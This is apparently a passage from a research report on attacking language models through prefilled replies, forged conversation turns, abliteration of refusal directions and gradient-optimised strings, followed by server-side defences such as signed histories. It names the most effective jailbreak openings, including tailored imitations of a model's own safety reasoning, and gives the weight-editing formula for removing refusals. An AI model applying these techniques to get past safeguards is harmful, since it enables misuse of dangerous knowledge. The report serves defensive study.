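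| GLM-4.7 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 91 | 30 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6 | 87 | 7 | 97 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1 | 32 | 1 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67 | 93 | 93 | 98 |

The prefilled rates mean little unless they are compared with the rates without a prefill. Without one, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93% of the requests at least once and Kimi-K2-Thinking refused nearly all of them, yet the two models look equally weak in the last column.

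Both attackers made 115 attempts, but the plain attacker, used as the baseline, sent the same words each time, while the prefilling attacker used 23 different strategies. Rewording the plain request 115 times might have worked better than repeating it, so part of the gap between the last two columns could come from variety. This is less of a concern in the five-try columns, where each prefilled rate comes from a single strategy and the gap for Kimi-K2-Thinking is still 84 percentage points.

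Success depended heavily on the opening. Across the six recent models, a general promise to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests on average, even with five variants. A promise that named the subject of the request reached 47.1%. The three best strategies were an imitation of a system message that approved the request (73.7%), an invented scholarly citation on the subject (67.5%) and the start of a set of instructions (67.3%). Openings with reversed words, stray punctuation or emojis mostly failed. These results fit the kettle example, where the model has room to refuse after a friendly first sentence but very little after half a discount code.

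Results for individual models often differed widely from the averages, and some strategies worked well on only one or two models. For instance, an opening in another language was especially effective against gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2-Thinking. An attacker therefore can't assume that a strategy tested on one model will work on another.

Larger models were hardly safer. The Llama 3 chat models range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and attacks on each of them succeeded for 97–98% of requests when the attacker could use every strategy. Rates this close to 100% could hide real differences, but the single best strategy also succeeded on 87–94% of requests, and its success rate did not fall steadily as the models grew. The larger models in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family did worse. Success with all strategies rose from 70% for the 4-billion-weight model to 78% and then 84% for the two larger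 ones. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the family's mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network runs for each token, may explain this. That seems doubtful, because the two gpt-oss models share the design and do not show the pattern.

### Writing the reasoning or writing the answer

An attacker who can prefill a reasoning model may be able to write the start of either its reasoning trace or its final answer. For gpt-oss-120b, this choice mattered more than anything else in the study. The table shows the percentage of ClearHarm requests that succeeded at least once in 115 tries. The last two columns show the results using each judge's verdict alone.

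| Part the attacker writes | Plain requests | Prefilled, both judges | Prefilled, gpt-oss-safeguard only | Prefilled, Qwen3Guard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning trace | 0.6 | 25.1 | 40.2 | 84.4 |
| Start of the answer, after empty reasoning | 29.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start of the answer, with no reasoning part | 18.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 100 |

When the attacker wrote the start of the reasoning trace, the model usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. With empty reasoning, it had no such step before continuing the answer from the imposed opening. The smaller gpt-oss-20b behaved the same way, with rates of 26% when the attacker started the reasoning trace and 99% when the attacker started the answer after empty reasoning. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 requests that includes fraud and disinformation, the rates for gpt-oss-120b were 18%,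 95% and 93%.

Skipping the reasoning accounts for part of the effect. Without an imposed opening, empty reasoning raised success on plain requests from 0.6% to 29.6%. Adding the opening raised it another 70 points, to 100%. A test that reported only the 100% would combine the effects of removing the model's reasoning and starting its answer, even though a hosted service might allow one without the other.

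The 25% figure depends heavily on the judges. Qwen3Guard alone would put it at 84%, but it also flagged at least one answer to 47% of the plain requests in that setting, compared with 8% for gpt-oss-safeguard. It probably misclassified some reasoning about harmful subjects as harmful, so it is sensible to require both judges to agree. The reasoning trace was harder to exploit than the answer according to either judge alone.

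By contrast, in other reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking), a successful prefill usually produced the harmful material inside the reasoning trace, often as step-by-step instructions. Many of these models then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted such cases as successes, which is right for an attacker who runs the model and can read everything it writes. A customer whose host hides the trace would see only the refusal, so the same success rates would overstate what that customer could obtain.

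They also tried to make these models skip their reasoning by marking it as finished before it began. This worked on DeepSeek-R1 and the original Qwen3 models, although the answers were often less detailed. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next mostly reasoned anyway.

The models that resisted general-purpose openings did worse against tailored ones. Because gpt-oss-120b tends to begin its reasoning with a short safety check, the researchers wrote an opening that imitated the check and ended in approval. Placed in the reasoning trace, it succeeded on 92.2% of requests, compared with 25.1% for all 115 general-purpose openings together. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, an imitation of the model's own reasoning succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy, and on 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. They report that tailoring the openings took little effort.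 The gpt-oss reasoning trace is therefore resistant partly because general-purpose openings don't look like gpt-oss reasoning, which is similar to what Ye and colleagues found when they imitated reasoning in a user's message.

### How useful the answers were

Software did all the scoring. The researchers read some answers themselves and found a few scoring errors in both directions, which they think did not affect the overall trends. They did not check whether the instructions in the answers were correct, because that would have required experts in dangerous subjects. They assume most are largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions, but a fluent answer about a weapon can contain an error that makes it useless.

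The success rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which had the lowest rates in the table of seven models above, depends heavily on the scoring rule. With 115 tries, the rate would be 96% if gpt-oss-safeguard were the only judge and 100% if Qwen3Guard were. The published rate is 75% because both judges had to count the same answer as a success. With the best single strategy, the separate rates are 88% and 97%, and the joint rate is 32%. A reader comparing this model with one from another study would need to know which rule each study used.

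Most of the requests were also general questions that a model can answer from memory, with little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues did not test specialised technical problems, but they measured how prefills affect ordinary ability. Without a prefill, gpt-oss-120b solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions. With empty reasoning and an imposed opening, its score fell by 10 to 54 points under almost every strategy. The tailored opening, which let the model reason, lowered its score by only 4.8 points. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing under most strategies.

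An attacker who suppresses gpt-oss-120b's reasoning therefore gets a less capable model, which matters little for a factual question but could matter a lot for a problem with many steps. The tailored opening avoids most of that loss, so defenders can't rely on it as a safeguard. The researchers found that trying every available prefilling strategy succeeded about as often as using copies of the models whose weights had been modified to remove refusals.

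Neither success rate is the chance that one chosen opening works on the first attempt. Someone running a model at home can make 115 attempts at little cost, with no host watching. A customer of a hosted service has to pay for the same attempts, which also leave a record of repeated harmful requests. The five-try figures are therefore closer to what that customer could expect, though they still assume the customer already knows the best strategy.

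### Which services accept a prefill

Anyone who has a model's weights can prefill its reply, because they assemble the token sequence themselves. API customers can prefill only if the host allows it, and not all hosts do.

Anthropic began removing prefill support on 5 February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6 without it, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*. *Claude API errors* now lists the same restriction for every model from Claude 4.6 onwards. If a request to one of these models ends with a partial assistant message, the server returns an error without passing the request to the model. Developers who prefilled an opening brace to get structured data can instead use a feature that fixes the output format. Older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still accept prefills, and Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 in January 2027.

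The newer Claude models accept a prefill in only one case. When a model declines a request, sometimes after part of the answer has reached the customer, the server may issue a token that discounts a retry with another model. According to Anthropic, the customer may attach the partial answer to the retry, and the token authorises that one prefill even on a model that normally rejects them. The customer must send the same request within five minutes and may add only what the first model wrote, and a mismatch returns an error. This lets the server check who wrote the opening, which the second model could not do.

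Anthropic's interface also limits customers' control over the model's reasoning, the part of the reply that proved decisive for gpt-oss-120b. It rejects a request if the customer has edited the reasoning in the latest assistant message, and customers cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent models.

Moonshot AI, by contrast, documents a prefilling feature for Kimi called "Partial Mode". When the final assistant message carries a special flag, the reply is forced to start with that message's text. The examples use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reasons by default, and in that case Moonshot instructs customers to send back the earlier reasoning along with the prefix.

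Alibaba Cloud's *Partial mode*, updated in February 2026, offers much the same feature for many Qwen models, including the closed Qwen-Max series and the open-weight Qwen3 models. It doesn't work while a model is in thinking mode. Huawei Cloud also provides prefix completion, and its example uses DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from another company.

Whether customers can prefill a hosted model's reply therefore depends on what the host allows, not on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A customer can prefill Alibaba's closed Qwen-Max but not a current Claude model. Huawei's customers can prefill DeepSeek-V3.2 without holding its weights, but another host could offer the same model and refuse prefills. If a test report describes a hosted model only as "closed" or "open-weight", readers can't tell whether the host allowed prefilling.

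How a service enables prefilling also affects people who reach the model through another company's website, such as a shop's. Kimi and Alibaba require an explicit flag, and Huawei requires a flag or a pair of settings. A visitor who can edit only the text of a conversation stored in his browser can't add these unless the shop's software passes them on. The older Claude models need no flag, so if the shop's software forwards a history that ends with an unfinished assistant message, the model continues it. The visitor can then prefill the reply without using any setting that the shop could notice or block.

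Withdrawing prefills from a hosted service does not change the model. The same gpt-oss-120b weights complied with 0.6% of plain requests and with 100% of requests when the attacker left the reasoning empty and wrote the start of the answer. A host that accepts only complete messages would block the second kind of request on its own service, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could still send it. Similarly, an error from the Claude API shows a tester that prefilling is unavailable, but not how Claude would continue a compliant opening if someone could impose one.

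Rejecting prefills doesn't stop an API customer from forging completed turns either. Claude Opus 4.7 rejects prefills, but some of the false dialogues that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed still worked on it.

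## What possession of the weights adds

Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can prefill its replies, even if the companies that host it block prefilling. Having the weights helps an attacker in two ways. First, the attacker can change any part of a system that runs on their own machine, so prefilling is only one of their options. Second, they can use what they learn from the weights to attack a copy on someone else's server, where they control very little.

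Researchers use the term "white-box access" both for reading a model's weights and for changing them. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) describe a white-box attacker who can modify any component of the model, run it locally and fine-tune it. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe one who can read the model's parameters and internal calculations, but they assume no fine-tuning or prefilling. Success rates from the two settings therefore aren't comparable.

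### What a weight holder can change

| What the weight holder changes | What happens | Safeguard it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Any text can appear in any role, including the start of the reply | The host's control over roles and prefills |
| Sampling settings | The software draws unlikely tokens more often | The host's fixed settings |
| Surrounding software | No other program reads the requests or answers | Filters, logs, usage limits and account bans |
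| Internal activations | The model computes with altered intermediate values while it runs | Trained refusals, for as long as the change is active |
| Weights, by direct editing | The edited copy keeps its new behaviour wherever it runs | Trained refusals |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | The model learns from examples that the weight holder chooses | Trained refusals, and sometimes the model's lack of a harmful skill |

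Changing the template, the settings or the surrounding software does not alter the trained model, which may still refuse. But the protection that a host adds disappears. For instance, a guard model is a separate program that someone running the main model at home need not install. Struppek and colleagues point out that open-weight models must therefore rely mainly on the refusals they learned in training. Even these depend partly on the settings. Young (2026) used the same sampling settings for every model in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, a comparison of ways to remove refusals, because refusal is highly sensitive to them.

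The remaining changes act directly on refusals. Someone with the weights can read and overwrite a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, while it runs. Ye and colleagues read them with a probe to measure role confusion.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), a few harmful examples can break a model's safety training, and this also exposes some closed models whose hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. Those hosts can at least inspect the examples customers upload. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new harmful skills, although in OpenAI's own worst-case test gpt-oss-120b stayed below the company's threshold for high biological, chemical or cyber capability.

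### Removing refusal from the weights

Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. For each token, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Harmful requests tend to shift this point in a particular direction compared with harmless ones. Young recounts that Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 chat models in 2024. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal.

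Let r be this direction, written as a vector of length 1, and let W be one of the weight matrices that contribute to the activations. An earlier study by the same researcher, Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, gives the edit as

W′ = W − α r rᵀ W

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the matrix can no longer produce any output along r. In a toy case with two dimensions, if r is (1, 0) and the original output is (3, 4), the edited output is (0, 4). The edit deletes the part that lies in the refusal direction and leaves the rest alone, so the model can stop refusing and still write fluently. Real edits are messier. The direction that an attacker estimates also carries some harmless information, and researchers disagree about whether a single direction accounts for all refusal.

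Struppek and colleagues compared abliterated copies of three models with the prefills described above. They sent each abliterated copy the plain ClearHarm requests, five times each. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows which method's answers GPT-5.2 preferred, and how often, when it compared the best answer from each method.

| Model | Unedited, plain, 5 tries | Abliterated, plain, 5 runs | All prefills, 115 tries | Preferred answers |
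|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1 | 78.2 | 75 | Abliterated (92.2%) |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6 | 91.6 | 97 | Abliterated (85.8%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 98.3 | 100 | Prefilled (86.9%) |

Abliteration and prefilling succeed about equally often when the attacker has all 115 prefills. The researchers may have counted a request as a success if any of its five runs produced a harmful answer, as they did elsewhere. If so, it is fairer to compare abliteration with the best single prefill strategy, given five tries. In that comparison, abliteration scored 46 points higher on Qwen3-Next Thinking, and the two methods were much closer on the other two models.

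The preferences are weaker evidence than the success rates because GPT-5.2 was the only judge and it assessed clarity, completeness and depth, so an answer could win even if its instructions didn't work. The researchers call the comparison preliminary. Still, margins this wide probably reflect a real difference in detail. The margins also depend on the prefill. With an opening tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking, prefilled answers won 28.5% of comparisons, up from about 8%.

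Young tested five pairs of older and newer models, using 972 harmful prompts and a guard model to label refusals, and found no general trend towards editing methods failing more on the newer models. The developer of one newer editing method had reported that the older, direction-based ones increasingly fail on recent models. In Young's tests, direction-based methods left 37 percentage points more refusals in the newer OLMo model than in its predecessor, but about one point fewer in the newer Mistral model. The newer method, which assumes no particular direction, left 26 points fewer in the newer Gemma model and 34 points more in the newer Qwen. Most of these figures come from one run per model and method. When Young repeated the runs on two small models, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9 points, and only the OLMo increase clearly exceeds that kind of variation.

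A model that resists one attempt to remove its refusals may not resist a better one. Young's most effective edit of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026, cut its refusals from 90% to 14%, but a version that someone else had already published refused 1.4% of the same prompts. Olmo-3.1-32B refused 84% before editing, 11% after Young's most effective edit, and 0.7% in the version already published.

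### What a public copy teaches an attacker

A visitor to the kitchen shop's website can rehearse attacks on a private copy if the shop uses an open-weight model. With the weights, he can also calculate gradients, which guide the search for wording that works. Suppose he adds a string of text s to a request x and wants the reply to begin with a compliant opening y. He can measure his distance from that goal with a loss,

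L(s) = −log P(y | x, s)

which falls as the opening becomes more likely. The gradient of L estimates how the loss would respond to a change in each part of s, so he can try the most promising changes first instead of guessing among tens of thousands of tokens. Without the weights, he would have to send each variation to the server and look at the reply.

In this attack, a successful string makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying, whereas a prefill sets that opening directly. The attacker can type the string into a message box, even on a service that rejects prefills. AI agents can now improve the method used to search for these strings. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

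An attack transfers when wording found on one model also works on another. If the attacker's copy and the shop's copy have the same weights, the same token sequence gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. But the shop's context will differ from the attacker's, because it includes a system prompt that he probably can't see and perhaps a product page. He can prepare for the hidden prompt by testing his wording with many invented system prompts.

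Businesses often fine-tune an open model before they deploy it, which changes the weights. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how well attacks survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, each on five ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. They then attacked the fine-tuned versions with text optimised using only the public originals. A standard gradient attack succeeded on 9–40% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 30–70% when it used the fine-tuned model's own gradients.

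The researchers also designed an attack to transfer from the public model to fine-tuned versions of it. They fine-tuned several variants, recorded which attacks still worked on them, and looked for a pattern in the public model's activations that predicted which would. Steering the search towards that pattern raised the success rate to 63–89%. Storing the fine-tuned weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, made little difference. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, because the same team fine-tuned both the variants used to develop the attack and the models it was tested on.

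*Snare* (2026), a paper about defending against optimised strings, found much less transfer. Strings tuned to a base model stopped working entirely on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The attack by Tan and colleagues, which they built to transfer, succeeded on 66–85% of requests against their own LoRA versions. That design probably explains much of the difference, so a business can't count on light fine-tuning for protection.

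Transfer to closed models from other developers is much less reliable. In early work that Cai and colleagues summarise, strings tuned on small open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives newer figures for two attacks of this type, and an attacker would have had trouble predicting either attack's results from the other's. After repeated queries, one succeeded on 97% of requests with Llama 2 but only 13% with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. The other succeeded on 2% with Llama 2, 9% with GPT-4o and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.

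Image attacks did no better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images tuned to a 7-billion-weight open model. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests with the paper's best attack and 24% without an attack. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 20% with that attack and 30% without one. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the difference in size between the models. Transfer also depends on which model is used to tune the attack. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), strings tuned on Llama 3.2 worked better on the less strictly aligned Qwen than strings tuned on Qwen did on Llama.

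*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that publishing one model's weights may reduce the safety of all models. The evidence supports this fairly well for models built on the published weights, but it is weak and inconsistent for unrelated closed models. All the closed models tested are now more than a year old.

### The cheapest-route argument

Even if a developer trained an open-weight model so well that it never gave a forbidden answer in response to a forged turn or prefill, that training might do little to limit what someone with the weights could get from the model.

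Someone who holds the weights and wants a forbidden answer can forge turns, prefill the reply, alter activations, edit the weights or fine-tune the model, because they control what runs on their machine.

Several of these routes do not involve the context at all. The three abliterated models above answered 78–98% of plain requests, sent with no forged history or prefill. Training a model to recover from a compliant opening would not necessarily protect it from abliteration. Developers can train against abliteration too, but that is a separate defence.

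The argument also assumes that people take the route that costs them least, counting time, money, skill and any loss of quality. If the available routes cost c₁, …, cₙ, then the cost of misuse is

C = min(c₁, …, cₙ)

Blocking every context attack removes some entries from this list, but C then rises only to the lowest entry that remains. A defence against context manipulation therefore cannot by itself limit misuse by weight holders. As an invented example, suppose writing a good prefill takes an hour and editing the weights takes a day. A perfect defence against prefills would raise the time needed for misuse only from an hour to a day, however much the developer spends on it.

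A day's work may still deter some people. Young's 2025 study describes safety training that anyone can remove as a "speed bump", which would still slow some attackers. Editing also takes some skill and can go wrong. In Young's 2026 study, one edit left Gemma-4-31B refusing as often as before, and another cut the model's average score on five ability tests by 21 points.

Most edits did less damage. Across the 42 models in the main comparison, the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Mathematics scores seem to suffer most. In the 2025 study, scores on a set of school problems changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, depending on the tool and the model. Editing also makes a model comply with more unsafe requests without making it much more capable. In a test Young cites, an edit raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46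 to 0.50.

Closing the context routes might therefore slow some attackers down and leave them with worse answers. With gpt-oss-120b, an attacker who lost access to prefills would probably see this drop in quality, because GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answers above the abliterated ones in 87% of comparisons.

The reply is that only one person has to do the editing. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, many suited to home computers. Before November 2025, abliteration required a working knowledge of the network's internals. Then a free tool reduced it to one command, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

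Someone who downloads one of these models does not need the skill it took to make it. In the invented example, if the download takes ten minutes, it was already faster than the hour spent on a prefill, so even a perfect defence against prefills would not make misuse take any longer. The user does not need suitable hardware either, because at least one commercial service sells access to uncensored models through an API.

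These counts are a better measure of supply than of misuse. A language model classified the repositories, and 10a Labs did not check its accuracy against human labels. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger total of 11,598, which includes base models that never had safeguards. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications built on uncensored models. It classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, and the purpose of the rest was ambiguous.

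The reply answers the points about effort and skill well, but the point about quality only partly. The published versions that beat Young's own edits had average scores within a point of the originals. However, about 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have only 3 to 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough for laptops but far smaller than the most capable open models. Downloaders also have to trust a stranger's file. *Can Open Be Too Open?* warns that an attacker can tamper with a model and redistribute it under the original name.

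The argument is also limited to what a person can get from a model run on their own computer. Blocking forged turns in a kitchen shop's chatbot does little to keep a forbidden recipe from someone who can download an uncensored model instead. But no downloaded copy contains the shop's discount codes or another customer's data, so anyone who wants those has to attack the shop's own server. For these attackers, the weights are useful only for practising the attack, and blocking context manipulation on the server removes one of the few routes they have.

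### Copies that nobody can recall

When a company finds a weakness in a hosted model, it can add a filter, refuse a type of request or retire the model for everyone at once. It may also be able to identify from its logs who has been exploiting the weakness. OpenAI gave up these options for other people's copies of gpt-oss when it released the weights.

A developer can publish a safer version of a model but cannot repair copies already downloaded, and the owners of those copies need not install the new version. Attack methods continue to improve, so a model that withstands every known attack at its release may be vulnerable to one discovered two years later.

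Monitoring is equally limited. 10a Labs could count applications because the developers had published their code, but a person who runs a model privately publishes nothing to count. Licences can be enforced only if someone notices a breach. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the uncensored models behind the applications they identified were being used in breach of their licences.

Removing a model from a website does not remove copies elsewhere. One account on Hugging Face published 936 compressed versions of uncensored models. The account and its models disappeared from the site after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies persisted under other accounts. A third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms. Three accounts produced 52% of all the compressed versions, so platforms could slow the distribution of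 new copies by acting against those accounts, but this would not affect files that people have already saved.

A business that serves an open-weight model has the powers the developer gave up, but only over its own server. If someone publishes a string of text that defeats the kitchen shop's model, the shop can screen for it, switch to another model or block the visitor who sent it.

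## Defences run by the operator of the server

Every message to the kitchen shop's own chatbot passes through software that the shop controls, although the shop can't stop anyone from experimenting with a downloaded model at home. That software can check who wrote each part of a conversation before the chat template turns it into tokens, because the model can't verify this afterwards.

### Keeping the history on the server

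The simplest protection is for the server to accept only the new message from the browser and take the earlier turns from its own records. The visitor who invented a 40% discount then has no stored copy of the conversation to edit.

Russinovich and Salem list storing chat history on the server first among their remedies for the Context Compliance Attack, but they warn that keeping every user's chats can be expensive. The operator also has to decide how long to keep private conversations. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but its "conversation objects" have no such limit.

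A conversation stored on a server is only as trustworthy as the software that writes to it. OpenAI lets API customers add up to 20 items at a time to a stored conversation, including assistant messages, which its reference page describes as "presumed to have been generated by the model". A shop might use this to restore its own old chats. But if the shop's software copies messages from a visitor's browser into the stored conversation, the visitor can add forged turns that look like all the others.

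The shop must also check which visitor each conversation belongs to. Otherwise, if the browser supplies the conversation's identifier, a visitor who learns the identifier of another customer's chat could continue that chat.

### Signing a history that the browser keeps

A server that doesn't store conversations can sign them instead. It sends each message to the browser with a tag and checks the tags when the browser returns the history. Russinovich and Salem consider this easier to scale than storing conversations.

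The tag is a message authentication code. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the general method. The signer computes a tag from a secret key and the message, for example by hashing the two together, and anyone with the same key can check the tag by recomputing it. A hash function turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length, and it is infeasible to find two texts with the same value. HMAC, a standard way of building these tags, mixes in the key twice to avoid known weaknesses in simply joining the key to the message.

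For a conversation, each tag can also include the one before it:

tᵢ = HMAC(k, conversation ID, i, role, content, tᵢ₋₁)

Here k is a key that never leaves the shop's server, i is the message's position and t₀ is a fixed starting value. The server tags the visitor's message when it arrives and the assistant's reply when the model finishes it. The server must encode the fields so that their boundaries are clear, or two different messages could produce the same input.

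Suppose conversation K7 contains these four messages. The tags are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Role | Content | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Is there a discount on the steel kettle? | 9f2c |
| 2 | Assistant | Yes, 10% off this week. | 41ab |
| 3 | User | Does that include today? | c07e |
| 4 | Assistant | Sorry, the offer ended yesterday. | 5d38 |

The visitor first tries changing "10%" to "40%" in message 2. The server recomputes the tag from the edited text and gets a value other than 41ab. The visitor can't supply the right tag for the edited message because he doesn't have k. The server would detect the edit even if it compared only the last tag, since t₃ depends on t₂ and t₄ depends on t₃.

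Next he copies a genuine message and its tag into K7 from another conversation, M3, in which the assistant offered him 40% off a dented kettle. The server recomputes the tag with K7's identifier and preceding tag, so the result doesn't match the copied tag. The preceding tag alone would usually expose a copied message, but the identifier is needed for the first message of a conversation because t₀ is the same in every conversation.

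Finally, he deletes messages 3 and 4 and sends the first two with their original tags, followed by "Great, I'll take it." The history passes the check because the server computed both tags before the assistant withdrew the offer. The model then reads a conversation in which the discount was never withdrawn.

To catch this, the server also has to record the number and tag of each conversation's latest turn. For K7 it would store 4 and 5d38, and would then reject a history ending in 41ab. The record takes a few dozen bytes however long the conversation gets. The server doesn't need the record to detect messages deleted from the middle, because deleting them breaks the chain.

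Honest users also go back to earlier turns in many chat products, to reword a question or ask for a new answer, which starts a new branch from a shortened history. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a signing system that allows such branches. It links each question and answer to the previous pair by hash, combines the ends of all the branches into one value for the conversation, and combines the conversation values into one for the account. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces its value with one that marks the deletion, so the record still shows that a conversation existed. In a Python prototype, the main cryptographic operations took at most a few milliseconds, and the extra data added 0.9% to the storage for 21 KB of text.

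Xing and colleagues designed the system for legal evidence. The shop's HMAC would be of little use for this because anyone who holds k can tag any text. The shop could invent a conversation and tag it, and a court could not tell that it was fake. In Xing and colleagues' system, the user and the server both sign the account's value, and a third party can check the signatures but cannot produce them. The user's devices also compare signed values with one another to detect a server that shows them different histories.

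### What Anthropic's interface checks

By default, the client supplies the conversation history to Anthropic's interface for Claude, but the interface also has several of these protections. One is what Anthropic calls a thread: the server holds the history, and the customer continues it by naming the previous response.

According to Anthropic's list of errors, a customer can continue each response in a thread only once. This has the same effect as recording the latest turn, so K7's shortened history would fail. A second request also fails if it arrives while the first is still running, and some settings must stay the same throughout the thread. By contrast, OpenAI lets a customer start a new branch from an earlier response while that response remains available. This is convenient for developers, but a shop that let visitors choose the starting point would accept shortened histories.

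Threads can protect the shop from its visitors if the shop keeps their identifiers on its own server. The shop can still open a thread with an invented conversation, so threads don't protect Anthropic from the shop.

Anthropic also signs some of the material that customers send back. When a conversation gets too long, the server can condense old turns into a summary, which the customer then sends in their place. Anthropic rejects the summary if its text no longer matches the signature.

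Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article, describes a much broader check. API customers receive Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which they return with later requests. On recent models, the server checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages match those used to generate the block, and returns an error if they do not. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

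This check ties a signed item to everything before it, as the chained tags do, but it protects Claude's reasoning rather than the conversation. Without the check, a user could edit the messages before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. A developer who needs to edit old turns can choose to have the affected blocks dropped, and the server then accepts the edited conversation.

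An attacker can also avoid the check by inventing the whole conversation, because an invented conversation need not contain any reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud, states that customers may omit reasoning blocks from previous turns unless they are using tools with extended thinking. Google's *Thought signatures* states that Gemini 3 customers must similarly return the encrypted reasoning while the model is calling functions, or the request fails.

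A token can authorise a single prefill so that a second Claude model can finish an interrupted answer. This is a stricter check because the token covers the visible words of the reply. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the system prompt, messages and tools must also be identical to those in the refused request, but the customer may change the model, the length limit and the sampling settings. On Anthropic's own platform, the token works only for the organisation and workspace that received the refusal.

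The server stores nothing about the token, so the token itself presumably contains the proof that the retry is genuine. Without a record, the server also can't easily tell whether a token has already been used, which may be one reason tokens expire after five minutes. An attacker would gain little by reusing a token, because it only allows them to prefill words that a Claude model has already written.

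### Comparing the checks in one test

Giovanny and colleagues built a harness that tests different defences against the same attacks. They ran 3,249 sessions with models from the Gemini, GPT and GLM families. A standard session has 15 turns. The first four are genuine, a false claim appears in the fifth, and the rest show whether the model adopts it. The claim may come from an altered history, a fabricated source or an instruction to treat it as true.

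The history check stores a hash of the conversation after each turn and recomputes it before the next. It caught all 126 altered histories with Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and flagged none of 600 sessions with an unaltered history. This is expected, because a changed history gives a different hash whichever model reads it, so the result mainly confirms that the software works.

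The basic check used no secret key. When the attacker could also store a new hash for the altered history, the check caught 0 of 20 changes. A keyed tag would have stopped that attacker unless he had stolen k. However, someone who can write to the shop's database could still restore an old history with its tags and the old record of the latest turn. The shop should therefore keep that record somewhere a database intruder can't change it.

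Catching the changes made little difference to what the models wrote, because the models rarely adopted a claim from an altered history anyway. Without a defence, they did so in 0.1% to 5.6% of turns, depending on the model and the type of alteration. For one type, GLM-4.5-Air's rate was 2.5% without the defence and 2.7% with it. Forged turns had far larger effects in the tests on website chatbots, so the check is much more useful to a shop than one would expect from these adoption rates.

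The check also missed the researchers' target of adding less than 5% to response times. The median increase was 11.6% for Gemini and 13.8% for GLM. Computing a hash takes microseconds, so most of the delay probably came from something else, such as variation in the hosted models' response times.

Four older defences against prompt injection, including marking outside text with delimiters and repeating the real task after it, caught only 10% of altered histories. In the harness they also flagged 35–50% of harmless sessions, because the words that trigger them, such as "peer-reviewed", turn up in ordinary conversation. Each rate comes from 20 sessions, so the true figure behind the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. If the shop had 10,000 chats a day, ten of them attacks, a filter that flagged 35% of harmless chats would inconvenience about 3,500 honest customers a day.

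Two newer gates worked much better against overriding instructions that had a recognisable form. One removes the wrapper that makes a passage look like an instruction and treats the rest as data. The other rejects outside material only if it is presented as an instruction. With either gate, the models adopted the false claim in at most 1.2% of turns, and neither gate flagged any harmless turns.

The researchers then reworded the attack, stating the false claim as an accepted fact without brackets or telltale vocabulary. Gemini adopted the claim in 48.6% of turns with no defence, 49.5% with the first gate and 47.7% with the second. This small follow-up test used only one model, but it leaves little doubt that the gates were detecting the form of the original attack.

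### The coverage theorem

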